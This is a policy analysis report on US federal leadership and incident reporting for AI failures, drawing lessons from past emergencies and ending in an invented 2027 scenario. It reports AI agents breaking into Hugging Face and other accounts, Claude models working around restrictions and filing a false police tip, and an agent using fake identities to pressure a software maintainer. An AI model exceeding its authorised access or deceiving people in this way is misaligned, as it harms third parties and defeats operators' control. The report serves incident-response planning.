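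*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, defines an AI "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action against its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. It recommends that developers notify the government of such incidents. The July incident fits this definition well. But on November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

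### Three proposals and three departments

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to take any of these steps (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The department could also order companies to report incidents, and each violation could cost a developer up to $20 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

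Other members of Congress favored different agencies. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. Under their proposal, the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security. Warner had already proposed compulsory NSA testing before release, and said the incident proved the need for it.

These proposals could be compatible, since stopping a model, auditing a company and testing a product are separate jobs. But if Congress passed all three, a developer would deal with Homeland Security, Commerce and the Pentagon's NSA over the same model, and would still need to know which to call first. Pipeline operators had a similar problem before the Colonial shutdown.

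The Kill Switch Act at least names a department that could act in an emergency, which would help if a developer refused to stop a harmful model or could no longer stop it. The Act would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack ended a week before anyone knew which model to shut down. An order could have stopped the agents inside OpenAI's own network, but only if the government had found them before OpenAI did.

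Homeland Security would also depend on other agencies for technical advice, since CAISSI belongs to Commerce. Having to consult two other cabinet-level officials could delay its response while a model was still causing harm. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill by the end of the year, but as of early December it does not appear to have passed.

### Investigations after the event

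State officials acted sooner than most federal ones. A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, and Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation on August 24, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and asked for internal documents by October 1, CyberScoop reported.

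At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Meta reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic made a second disclosure on October 9, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

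In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...". A faster federal response could not have shortened that delay, because only Anthropic had the records showing where the tip came from.

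The most powerful federal investigator was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

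The FTC could act without a new law because it already had power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can compel a company to produce evidence, which CISA could not do after the Colonial attack. But its inquiry concerns whether companies treated consumers unlawfully, so its questions may differ from a safety investigator's.

The inquiry could also discourage companies from reporting problems early. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead Jay Clayton's AI task force, which wants prompt warnings from developers. A company's lawyers may hesitate to send the task force a frank early account if the FTC could use it against the company later. Neither body has publicly explained how it would handle this conflict. There is no evidence yet that any company has withheld a report for this reason.

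### How much a limited incident can prove

Many commentators called the July incident a warning shot, but some cautioned against reading too much into it. Advisor Perspectives' opinion article *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) blamed human failures, saying that OpenAI had turned off the normal safeguards, supplied the tools and failed to contain behaviour that its own test had prompted. The article criticised "incoherent policy" and called for better cyber defences, but did not regard the incident as a robot uprising. Just Security described the recent incidents as bounded failures that people could learn from with little harm done.

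The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, although the agents obtained some private data and login details. OpenAI (2026) said the agents also used four accounts on other online services. One belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

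The incident is weak evidence about how agencies would share the lead in an emergency. They had no scarce specialists to allocate and no essential service to restore, and Hugging Face had ended the attack on its systems before the public heard of it. The result for Hugging Face would have been much the same whether agencies coordinated well or did nothing. The quiet federal response therefore cannot show whether the existing arrangements work or would fail under pressure.

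The incident is better evidence about how quickly the government would learn what it was dealing with. Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI had the logs that could explain it, but a week passed before anyone connected the attack to the logs. The companies made the connection themselves, while one of them was trying to cancel exposed login details. Both companies were also unusually capable. Hugging Face had staff who could reconstruct an attack by AI agents within hours, and OpenAI chose to admit responsibility within about a day of making the connection.

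OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test. The federal government has published no comparable rule for an AI incident.

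## What the cases share and where they differ

No federal agency publicly took charge when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the harm was modest. In earlier cases too, confusion over which agency was in the lead was only loosely connected to damage. In the table, "on paper" refers to the law, directive or plan in force at the time.

| Case | Lead on paper | Who led in fact | Cause of the dispute | How long it lasted | Harm traced to it |
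|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA Flight 800, 1996 | NTSB | FBI | Suspicion of a bomb or missile | 16 months | Wasted effort; no proven delay to a safety measure |
| September 11, 2001 | FAA | FAA for air traffic; nobody for the whole response | Requests for fighters had to cross two departments | Under two hours | Possibly a lost chance to warn United 93 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | FBI for the crime, CDC for public health | Each ran its own investigation | The FBI held evidence the CDC needed | Six days at Brentwood | A small part of the delay in closing the plant |
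| Blackout, 2003 | A joint US–Canadian task force, set up the next day | The same | None | – | None |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Homeland Security Secretary | Brown, then Allen, alongside other commands | A new plan that few understood | Several weeks | Later military help, and perhaps a slower evacuation |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Coast Guard | Coast Guard, relying on BP | Governors expected hurricane rules | Much of the 87-day leak | Money spent on sand barriers that caught little oil |
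| Ebola in Dallas, 2014 | State and local officials | Local officials, with CDC advice | Local officials expected the CDC to take over | About two weeks | Possibly one nurse's infection |
| COVID-19, 2020 | HHS | Azar, Pence, FEMA and others | Repeated changes of lead | Most of the year | Risk of infection at an air base; competition for supplies |
| SolarWinds, 2020–21 | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office | The same, then a White House official | No overall lead | About two months | None shown |
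| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | FBI and CISA | Energy Department | The White House set aside the cyber plan | Settled by the third day | None shown |
| Texas floods, 2025 | FEMA | FEMA, subject to Noem's approval | A new spending rule | More than 72 hours | Late rescue teams and unanswered calls |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None for an AI incident | The two companies | No agency publicly took the lead | About a week | None shown |

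The length of a dispute did not reliably indicate how much harm it did. The FBI and the NTSB were at odds for more than a year, but the wreckage was in a hangar and could be examined later. On September 11, a delay of half an hour made a request for fighters useless.

Nobody seems to have traced a death in any of these cases to the dispute alone. The strongest evidence is of decisions that were delayed because officials did not know who was supposed to make them, such as whether to request fighters for United 93 and whether the military should deliver supplies after Katrina.

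### Eight recurring patterns

- The lead depends on a cause that nobody knows yet. TWA 800 looked like an attack for months, and the Hugging Face break-in looked like an ordinary crime until OpenAI recognised its own models. After the 2003 blackout, engineers and security investigators worked in parallel, so nobody had to guess.
- Investigators and protectors compete for evidence. NTSB staff could not get photographs of the TWA wreckage, and the CDC never examined the anthrax letters. In the Microsoft Exchange attacks, the FBI removed the hackers' programs from private servers without any known objection from CISA.
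- The named lead lacks the means to do the job. The Coast Guard had no equipment for a well a mile under water, and Birx had hardly any staff. The Energy Department, however, could estimate where fuel would run short after the Colonial shutdown.
- A new layer of management sits on top of an old chain of command. Katrina's principal federal official could not spend disaster money, and in 2025 FEMA had to wait for Noem. Operation Warp Speed was also new, but it had billions of dollars and the Pentagon's contracting staff.
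- News reaches the wrong agency and stays there. In 2003 the Secret Service waited two days to tell others about ricin in a letter to the White House. On September 11 the air defenders learned that American 77 was missing only because they had phoned about another aircraft. The FBI, by contrast, told CISA promptly about the Colonial attack.
- Authority for a drastic step comes late. Permission to shoot reached NORAD's north-eastern sector 28 minutes after the last airliner had crashed, and Brentwood stayed open for six days. But the FAA's managers in Herndon halted take-offs nationwide while headquarters was still discussing it.
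- Several officials speak at once. Postal workers heard conflicting accounts of what a nasal swab could show, and in 2020 the CDC reversed its testing advice within a month. The White House gave one clear date for booster shots in 2021, although the FDA had not finished its review.
- An appointee replaces the plan. Pence and Birx took over work that the pandemic plan gave to HHS, and Allen held a combination of posts that the Katrina plan did not provide for. During Hurricane Sandy, FEMA led as planned.

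### What after-action reports can prove

The evidence for most of these patterns comes from inquiries into failures. Governments rarely investigate emergencies that went well despite a confused command, so the record probably contains too few of them. Investigators also know how the event ended, which makes it easy to pick out the true report about United 93, but on the day a false report about American 11 was also circulating. Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, thought reducing this hindsight bias would be crucial to any British inquiry into COVID-19 (King's College London, *Hindsight bias a 'serious problem' for COVID inquiries*, 2021).

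Confusion over leadership is easy to find, because every large response involves several agencies and anyone who looks for overlapping roles will see them. Reiman and Rollenhagen, writing about safety management, borrow Erik Hollnagel's phrase for the same problem in accident investigations, "What–You–Look–For-Is-What-You-Find".

Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, reviewed reports on major incidents from the previous two decades and spent a day with eleven experienced incident managers. When asked what went wrong every time, several managers immediately named unclear, conflicting command structures, and everyone in the room nodded. One said the usual reply to "Who is in charge?" is "Of what?" The same complaint recurs across Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

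The complaint is common, but it is harder to establish whether poor command caused the harm. The managers had worked on several of the disasters the reports covered, so the two sources were not independent. Donahue and Tuohy also acknowledge that their review was informal.

A more systematic study, *Text Analysis of After Action Reports to Support Improved Emergency Response Planning* (2011), counted how often different problems appeared in 70 reports. Failed communications and shortages of equipment or training were common. Units rarely misunderstood or refused orders, though agencies can dispute the lead without anyone refusing an order. The reports contained too little about root causes and consequences for a full analysis of either.

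Inquiries may also recommend a new leader because doing so is a visible response. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many such reports exist mainly to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* makes a similar complaint about the director of national intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004 after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Not so smart intelligence* described turf wars between the new office and older agencies, including one over who briefed the president. Both are opinion articles, but the quarrel they describe closely resembles the one between the two federal officials during Katrina.

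The outcomes of these cases did not depend only on whether the lead was clear. FEMA's lead in Hurricane Maria was undisputed, yet about 2,975 people died. In early 2020 the CDC and the FDA both answered to Azar, and testing still failed. In Katrina, the Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people without waiting for anyone to settle who was in command. A clear lead might still help on average, but a dozen cases, most of them chosen because they involved trouble over the lead, cannot show by how much.

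### When overlapping agencies help

Reformers often try to remove overlap by merging agencies or giving each a separate task. The American political scientist Martin Landau argued against this in a 1969 paper, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He opened with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau thought public agencies needed spare capacity too, partly because in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

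Suppose an agency misses a danger one time in five. If a second agency misses it equally often, but for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. If a third does too, all three will miss it one time in 125.

Each approval added to a chain makes a request less likely to get through. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of 100 steps that each work 99% of the time, which together succeed about 37% of the time. The request for fighters on September 11 was supposed to go through five steps. If each step had worked 90% of the time, the request would have had a 59% chance of getting through. The Boston managers created a second route by phoning the military themselves.

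This advantage depends on agencies making different mistakes. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* explains that backups cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk that one cause disables them all. If a shared mistaken belief makes every agency miss one danger in ten, adding more agencies that hold it will not bring the miss rate below one in ten.

The CDC and the Army's scientists both expected a sealed envelope to hold most of the anthrax, so having a second opinion gave postal workers little protection. Palm Beach County's health department helped more because it acted on its own judgement. Agencies also have to share their findings. The ATF had blamed TWA 800's fuel tank by January 1997, but the FBI kept the ATF's report from officially reaching the NTSB.

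Government Executive summarises work by two law professors, Farber and O'Connell, who think that some conflicts between agencies prevent groupthink (*When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing*, 2018). But overlap has several costs:

- More agencies raise more false alarms. If any of three could close a mail plant, and each was wrongly alarmed one time in ten, there would be a needless closure about 27% of the time.
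- An agency may do less if it expects another to do the work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier accounts had ignored such problems by treating each agency's behaviour as fixed.
- Duplicate requests use up scarce resources. The 9/11 Commission complained that duplicated intelligence work put extra demands on agencies that were already stretched.

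Overlap also does not necessarily appear where it would be useful. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, attributes much of it to congressional committees protecting their own jurisdictions, which produces duplication "by accident rather than by design". Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, recommended looking first for failures that could be catastrophic and adding backups there, citing the Boeing 747's three inertial navigation systems as an example.

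Merging agencies may not remove the problem either. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, prefer to treat it as a coordination problem. Their reasoning, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, is that a merger would probably reproduce the same difficulties inside a larger bureaucracy. FEMA's experience in the Department of Homeland Security supports this argument.

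Overlap between agencies was most useful for noticing dangers and checking explanations. It was much more dangerous when more than one agency gave orders, as with the two groups of fighter jets over Washington on September 11.

### Research on incident command

Incident command began in the 1970s as a way to fight forest fires, and the federal government later required its use in every kind of emergency.

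In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters in which FEMA's search and rescue teams took part. They found that incident command worked best when the responders already belonged to a community, their tasks were routine, and few new groups or ways of working emerged. They concluded that trying to manage every disaster this way would probably not work as intended. The contrast between Mississippi and Louisiana during Katrina fits their findings.

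Training had not produced a common system by then. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said that police, firefighters and other responders usually trained separately and each used their own version of it. A fire chief who had worked in New Orleans recalled finding a different agency's command post every couple of blocks, with no coordination between them.

Moynihan found in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that none of the reviews after Katrina questioned the basic wisdom of incident command, although it seemed to have failed. The White House review instead criticised federal staff for not understanding it. That criticism may have been correct, but a system that works only after extensive joint training has a practical weakness in a rare emergency.

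There is less evidence about which alternative would work better. *The structure of effective governance of disaster response networks* describes an ideal network of responders based on the views of 25 top-level incident commanders. This model reflects what they believe works and does not compare the results of real disasters.

### Which reforms worked

Few reforms have faced a close repeat of the emergency that prompted them. The FAA's Domestic Events Network is probably the most convincing success, because nobody has to set up a conference call during an attack. One weakness, which redundancy theory would predict, is that a mistaken report reaches everyone at once, as happened with the Kentucky governor's aircraft in 2004.

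Dual-status commanders worked reasonably well in Hurricane Sandy because the president and the governors did not have to invent an arrangement during the storm. Joint training and a permanent liaison also improved cooperation between the FBI and the CDC.

TSA issued its reporting rule for pipelines in 20 days because it already had the power to do so, while the 2022 reporting law for other industries still had no final rule in November 2026.

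Reforms were less likely to last when they depended on an official's continued support. Congress created a White House pandemic office, but it had no staff for about a year. The 2006 protections for FEMA did not stop Noem from taking over the agency's spending decisions. The limit on principal federal officials was harder to evade because Congress barred the department from paying for one in a Stafford Act disaster.

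Exercises were useful only if somebody corrected the problems they revealed. Exercises held before Katrina and before COVID-19 revealed confusion over which agency would lead, and the same confusion returned in the real emergencies.

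## A hypothetical AI failure in hospitals, payments and power

This invented scenario takes place on a Tuesday in spring 2027 and assumes that the federal arrangements of December 2026 still apply. At 2 a.m. an AI company, "the developer", updates a widely used model. Thirty hospitals, a payments processor and a regional grid operator run AI agents on it. By 4 a.m. the agents at all of them have started taking harmful actions. For the first day nobody knows whether somebody has attacked the model, the update has an ordinary defect, or the agents are doing things no one told them to do.

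Organisations like these already use AI agents. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its foreign partners published advice on adopting them carefully, because agents were increasingly part of mission-critical environments. The scenario's timing is less realistic. Many customers reach a model through the developer's servers, so one update can affect them all at once, but cautious customers stay on an older version until they have tested the new one. A real failure might spread over several days, which would make the common cause harder to see.

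### Before 8 a.m. on Tuesday

Nurses notice first that the hospitals' agents have cancelled some drug orders and changed the doses in others. One patient has received too much of a medicine. The processor's agents are rejecting valid payments and sending others twice. Shortly before 8 a.m., the grid operator follows a faulty schedule from its agents, and customers using about 400 megawatts lose power for half an hour.

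Each organisation sees only its own problem, and its staff may not have a procedure for it. In the opinion article *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on cybersecurity, writes that by October 2026 few organisations had updated their response plans to cover AI incidents.

An attack would be a reasonable first guess. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from November 30, reported that hackers had used AI agents in numerous incidents, some at infrastructure organisations. An agent acting on its own can also look like a human attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project during British government tests. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's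 maintainer, who refused the code.

Older evidence suggests an accident rather than an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, studied 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. But those cases came from news reports and happened before companies used agents widely, so they are weak evidence about the odds in 2027.

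### Who must tell whom, and by when

Suppose that by 8 a.m. the developer and all its affected customers have concluded that they have a serious incident. Most of the legal deadlines would run from about then.

| Who reports | To whom | Time allowed | Latest arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Energy Department, about a large loss of power | 1 hour | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Grid operator | CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre, if grid control systems are compromised | 1 hour | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
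| Payments processor | The banks it serves | As soon as possible | No fixed time |
| Developer | A suitable public authority, under California's SB 53, if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
| Banks | Their main federal regulator | 36 hours | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
| Infrastructure companies | CISA, under CIRCIA, once its rule is in force | 72 hours | Friday, 8 a.m. |
| Developer | New York State, under the RAISE Act | 72 hours | Friday, 8 a.m. |
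| Developer | California's emergency services office, under SB 53 | 15 days | Two weeks later, on Wednesday |
| Hospitals | Health and Human Services, if the data of 500 or more patients has leaked | 60 days | About two months later |

The Paypers' November 2026 article "New York RAISE Act" gives the 72-hour and 15-day limits in the two state laws. The entry for CIRCIA, the reporting law Congress passed after the Colonial shutdown, is the least certain. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warned that the final rule could materially change the law's scope, so some of the hospitals might not have to report.

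The Energy Department would learn first, because its reporting rule depends on how much power is lost, not on the cause. Health and Human Services might hear last, although patients are in the most danger. Its 60-day rule covers breaches of medical privacy, so an agent that changed a dose without leaking data would not trigger it.

Several of the other duties depend on the cause. The banking rule covers any event that actually harms a computer system, so a defect would count. But federal definitions of a cyber incident usually require harm "without lawful authority", and the hospitals had given their agents permission to change orders. NIST, NSA and CISA point out in their October 2026 guidance that an agent can escape its operator's control without causing a cybersecurity incident, for example by making unauthorised payments or moving physical equipment.

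CISA's reporting form has a similar gap. Mascellino reported that the version CISA introduced in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A hospital's own AI agent does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

The developer might also doubt that it had to report, because on the first morning it would be hard to tell whether the harm met the state laws' high thresholds for casualties and damage. SB 53 also covers loss of control of a model that injures or kills somebody, so the one overdose might be enough to require a report in California, but only once the developer knew that it had lost control.

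These are deadlines, and frightened companies would probably call sooner. Colonial contacted the FBI on the day it found the ransomware. The bigger problem is that the early reports would go to different places. CISA could connect them if the hospitals and the processor called it voluntarily. Otherwise, the developer would probably be the first to see that the problems were related, because all the affected customers would be complaining to it.

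### Three explanations and several possible leads

By Tuesday afternoon, officials know that the failures involve the same model. Which of them can claim the lead depends on what they think happened.

| Explanation | Who could claim the lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, each for its own part | PPD-41 |
| An ordinary defect | Health and Human Services, the Treasury and Energy for their industries; the Homeland Security Secretary overall | Sector roles and HSPD-5 |
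| Uninstructed behaviour by the agents | The same departments, with Commerce's CAISSI and Jay Clayton's task force offering expertise | No public document names a lead |

Officials could use PPD-41 for all three, since it does not require an attacker, but NIST has been planning for them separately. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, with a separate programme of work on each. This division makes sense for technical advice, since a stolen model and a malfunctioning one need different repairs. It would be less useful on the first day of an emergency, when nobody could tell which advice to follow.

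If investigators found that the agents had read a message containing hidden instructions from a hacker, then under the October guidance the event would no longer count as primarily a loss of control, and the FBI would have a suspect to pursue.

Some emergency powers also depend on the cause. After a malicious cyberattack on the grid, the President can declare a grid security emergency, which lets the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders to grid operators. A software defect would not qualify. The Secretary has a separate power to address electricity shortages from any cause, so this gap is probably manageable, but lawyers would need to choose the right power quickly.

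Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. She recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every system before anyone starts using it, so that people know what to do in the meantime. The federal government could likewise name a temporary lead in advance, to serve until the cause was clear.

### Withdrawing the model

Anyone in government could ask the developer to withdraw the model, but no agency clearly has the power to order it. CISA could direct civilian federal agencies to stop using the agents, but not hospitals or banks. Commerce could use export controls to restrict foreign customers, which would not help Americans. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to order a withdrawal.

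The customers could switch off their own agents, and the developer could restore the previous version of the model for everyone. Restoring it would be the obvious first step if the update had caused the failure. It might not be enough if an attacker had stolen login details or had also tampered with the older version.

Agencies could reasonably want different things. Health officials might want the agents off immediately. The Energy Department might ask for an hour so that grid staff could take over by hand. The FBI might prefer to keep watching a suspected intruder. Brennen lists whether to watch or intervene among the matters an AI response policy should settle in advance. Withdrawing every agent could also hurt hospitals where the agents were working properly and staff no longer did the same tasks themselves.

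The public would want to know whether hospital treatment was safe and whether their money would arrive. The developer, the hospitals, the bank regulators, the Energy Department and the White House would all have reasons to speak, and agencies can easily end up speaking separately. CISA published an alert about hackers' AI agents on November 30, 2026, and FBI director Kash Patel promoted his own bureau's six-step security advice the next day, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). That did no apparent harm, because neither agency had to explain an emergency. But if one official in this emergency blamed hackers and another blamed the update, hospitals would not know whether to disconnect their networks or only their agents.

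### Wednesday to Friday

On Wednesday afternoon, about 36 hours after the update, the developer's engineers find evidence that it made the agents ignore limits on what they could do. The company restores the old version. The FBI keeps investigating, because somebody could have tampered with the data used to train the new one. Hospital staff spend the next two days checking drug orders by hand, while the processor reverses duplicate payments.

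The 72-hour reports to CISA and New York arrive by Friday morning, too late to help with the most urgent decisions, such as who should lead and whether to withdraw the model. They could still help protect other customers and establish what happened.

### Which old patterns would recur

Most of the eight patterns from earlier crises could recur in this scenario, though not all to the same degree.

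| Old pattern | Likely to recur? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lead depends on an unknown cause | Likely | Different explanations point to different agencies, and finding the right one could take weeks |
| Investigators and protectors compete for evidence | Unlikely, unless officials suspect a foreign state | The FBI and CISA can each have a copy of the logs |
| The lead lacks the means to do the job | Likely | Only the developer can repair the model |
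| A new layer sits on top of an old chain of command | Partly likely | Clayton's task force is new, but the FBI and CISA can act without its approval |
| News reaches the wrong agency and stays there | Likely | The victims report to different agencies, some of them days apart |
| Authority for a drastic step comes late | Partly likely | No agency can clearly order a withdrawal, but the developer and its customers need no permission |
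| Several officials speak at once | Likely | Three industries and the developer all have a public to reassure |
| An appointee replaces the plan | Likely | No public plan names a lead for an AI failure, and the President already has a task force to turn to |

The judgements about unknown causes and misdirected news have the best support, since the Hugging Face break-in involved both. The prediction about an appointee is weaker, because it rests mainly on what presidents did during Ebola, COVID-19 and SolarWinds. That prediction would be wrong if the classified annex to the June memorandum names a lead and officials follow it.

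### What would be new

The developer would have most of the evidence about the model. Companies had similar advantages in past crises, when BP knew more about its well than the Coast Guard did and Colonial had the logs that CISA wanted. But an AI developer may also be the only organisation able to search for similar failures elsewhere. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs to find the three cases of unauthorised access that it disclosed in July 2026. An agency would have needed the company's records to do that search.

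One company's decision to stop its model would also affect every industry at once. The nearest precedent is the FAA's order on September 11 for every aircraft to land. FAA managers had authority over civilian traffic and knew how to bring aircraft down safely. The developer could act just as quickly, but it would know much less about what each hospital or grid operator needed before the agents stopped.

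Agents can also act faster than officials can arrange a meeting. The Institute counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days in the Hugging Face attack, an average of one every 22 seconds. On September 11, the FAA joined the Pentagon's conference call 48 minutes after it began. At the Hugging Face rate, agents would have taken about 130 actions in that time. Many of those might be harmless, but at that speed staff need permission to switch off agents without waiting for a federal decision.

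### What exercises have tested

A tabletop exercise is a simulated emergency in which participants talk through their decisions. On June 13, 2024, CISA held the federal government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Over four hours, more than 50 experts practised sharing information after a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). CISA planned to use the lessons from this exercise and a second one in a playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook's working definition, which Raunak and Cihon quote, concerns attacks that compromise an AI system, so it would help less if a model harmed its users while working normally.

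In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise closer to the invented scenario at a symposium in Washington. Participants played agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system, and later saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that it seemed impossible to write one covering every threat. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concluded that current response models might not cope with the speed and ambiguity of an AI crisis.

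The Institute ran another exercise on the same theme that June. It later reported that both exercises had shown monitoring and response lagging well behind what AI systems could do. This evidence is useful but limited, because the organisers chose a difficult scenario and their public accounts do not record how long decisions took or which agency the players put in charge. Real officials might do better because they would have their own staff and legal advisers, or worse because lives would be at stake.

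Other exercises have rehearsed parts of the problem:

- Members of Congress practised responding to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in July 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. They knew they were under attack, which removes the hardest part of the first day.
- CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise centred on food and agriculture, found that organisations had trouble linking their technical response with their business response. A hospital would face the same difficulty if its computer staff switched off an agent without warning the nurses.
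- A former defence official told the Institute that military war games do not routinely include private companies, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* recounts. An AI exercise without a developer would leave out the participant with the most evidence.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, contingency plans for particular AI risks and a way to review incidents. It also recommended making CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, the lead agency for AI risks across the government.

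The exercises and reviews would be useful whichever agency led. Choosing CAISI to lead in an emergency is harder to defend. Its experts could test the faulty model and explain the results to other agencies, but it had no authority over hospitals or power companies and no experience of running a disaster response. It would be better suited to advising the lead agency.

### The case for using existing cyber plans

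Officials could reasonably treat the whole event as a cyber incident until they knew more. Two agencies could request a Cyber UCG on Tuesday, and the grid operator's involvement might require one. The developer could join the group, as Microsoft did during the Exchange attacks. The FBI could look for an attacker while CISA helped the victims, as PPD-41 intends.

CISA already deals with attackers' AI agents through its ordinary channels, and its November alert advised mostly familiar defences, such as installing patches and limiting access. It was also about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies and was setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If money ran short, the Homeland Security Secretary could declare a significant incident under a separate law, which the online guide PolicyRisk describes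 as a source of response funding.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 also supports this view. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes and soon announced that it had not been attacked. Repairs took days, but the government did not need a new lead agency to find the cause. An AI failure could be harder to diagnose, because agents that make bad decisions may appear to be working normally.

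Existing cyber plans would probably be enough if the developer recognised the problem within hours and cooperated. They would work less well if it disputed the cause or refused to withdraw the model, because a UCG cannot command a company. The plans also depend on companies being willing to share information. The law that protects businesses from liability when they share cyber threat information was due to expire on December 11, 2026, and banks and utilities wanted Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If it lapsed, a company's lawyers might delay its first call to CISA, when the agency would most need to compare what had happened in different industries.
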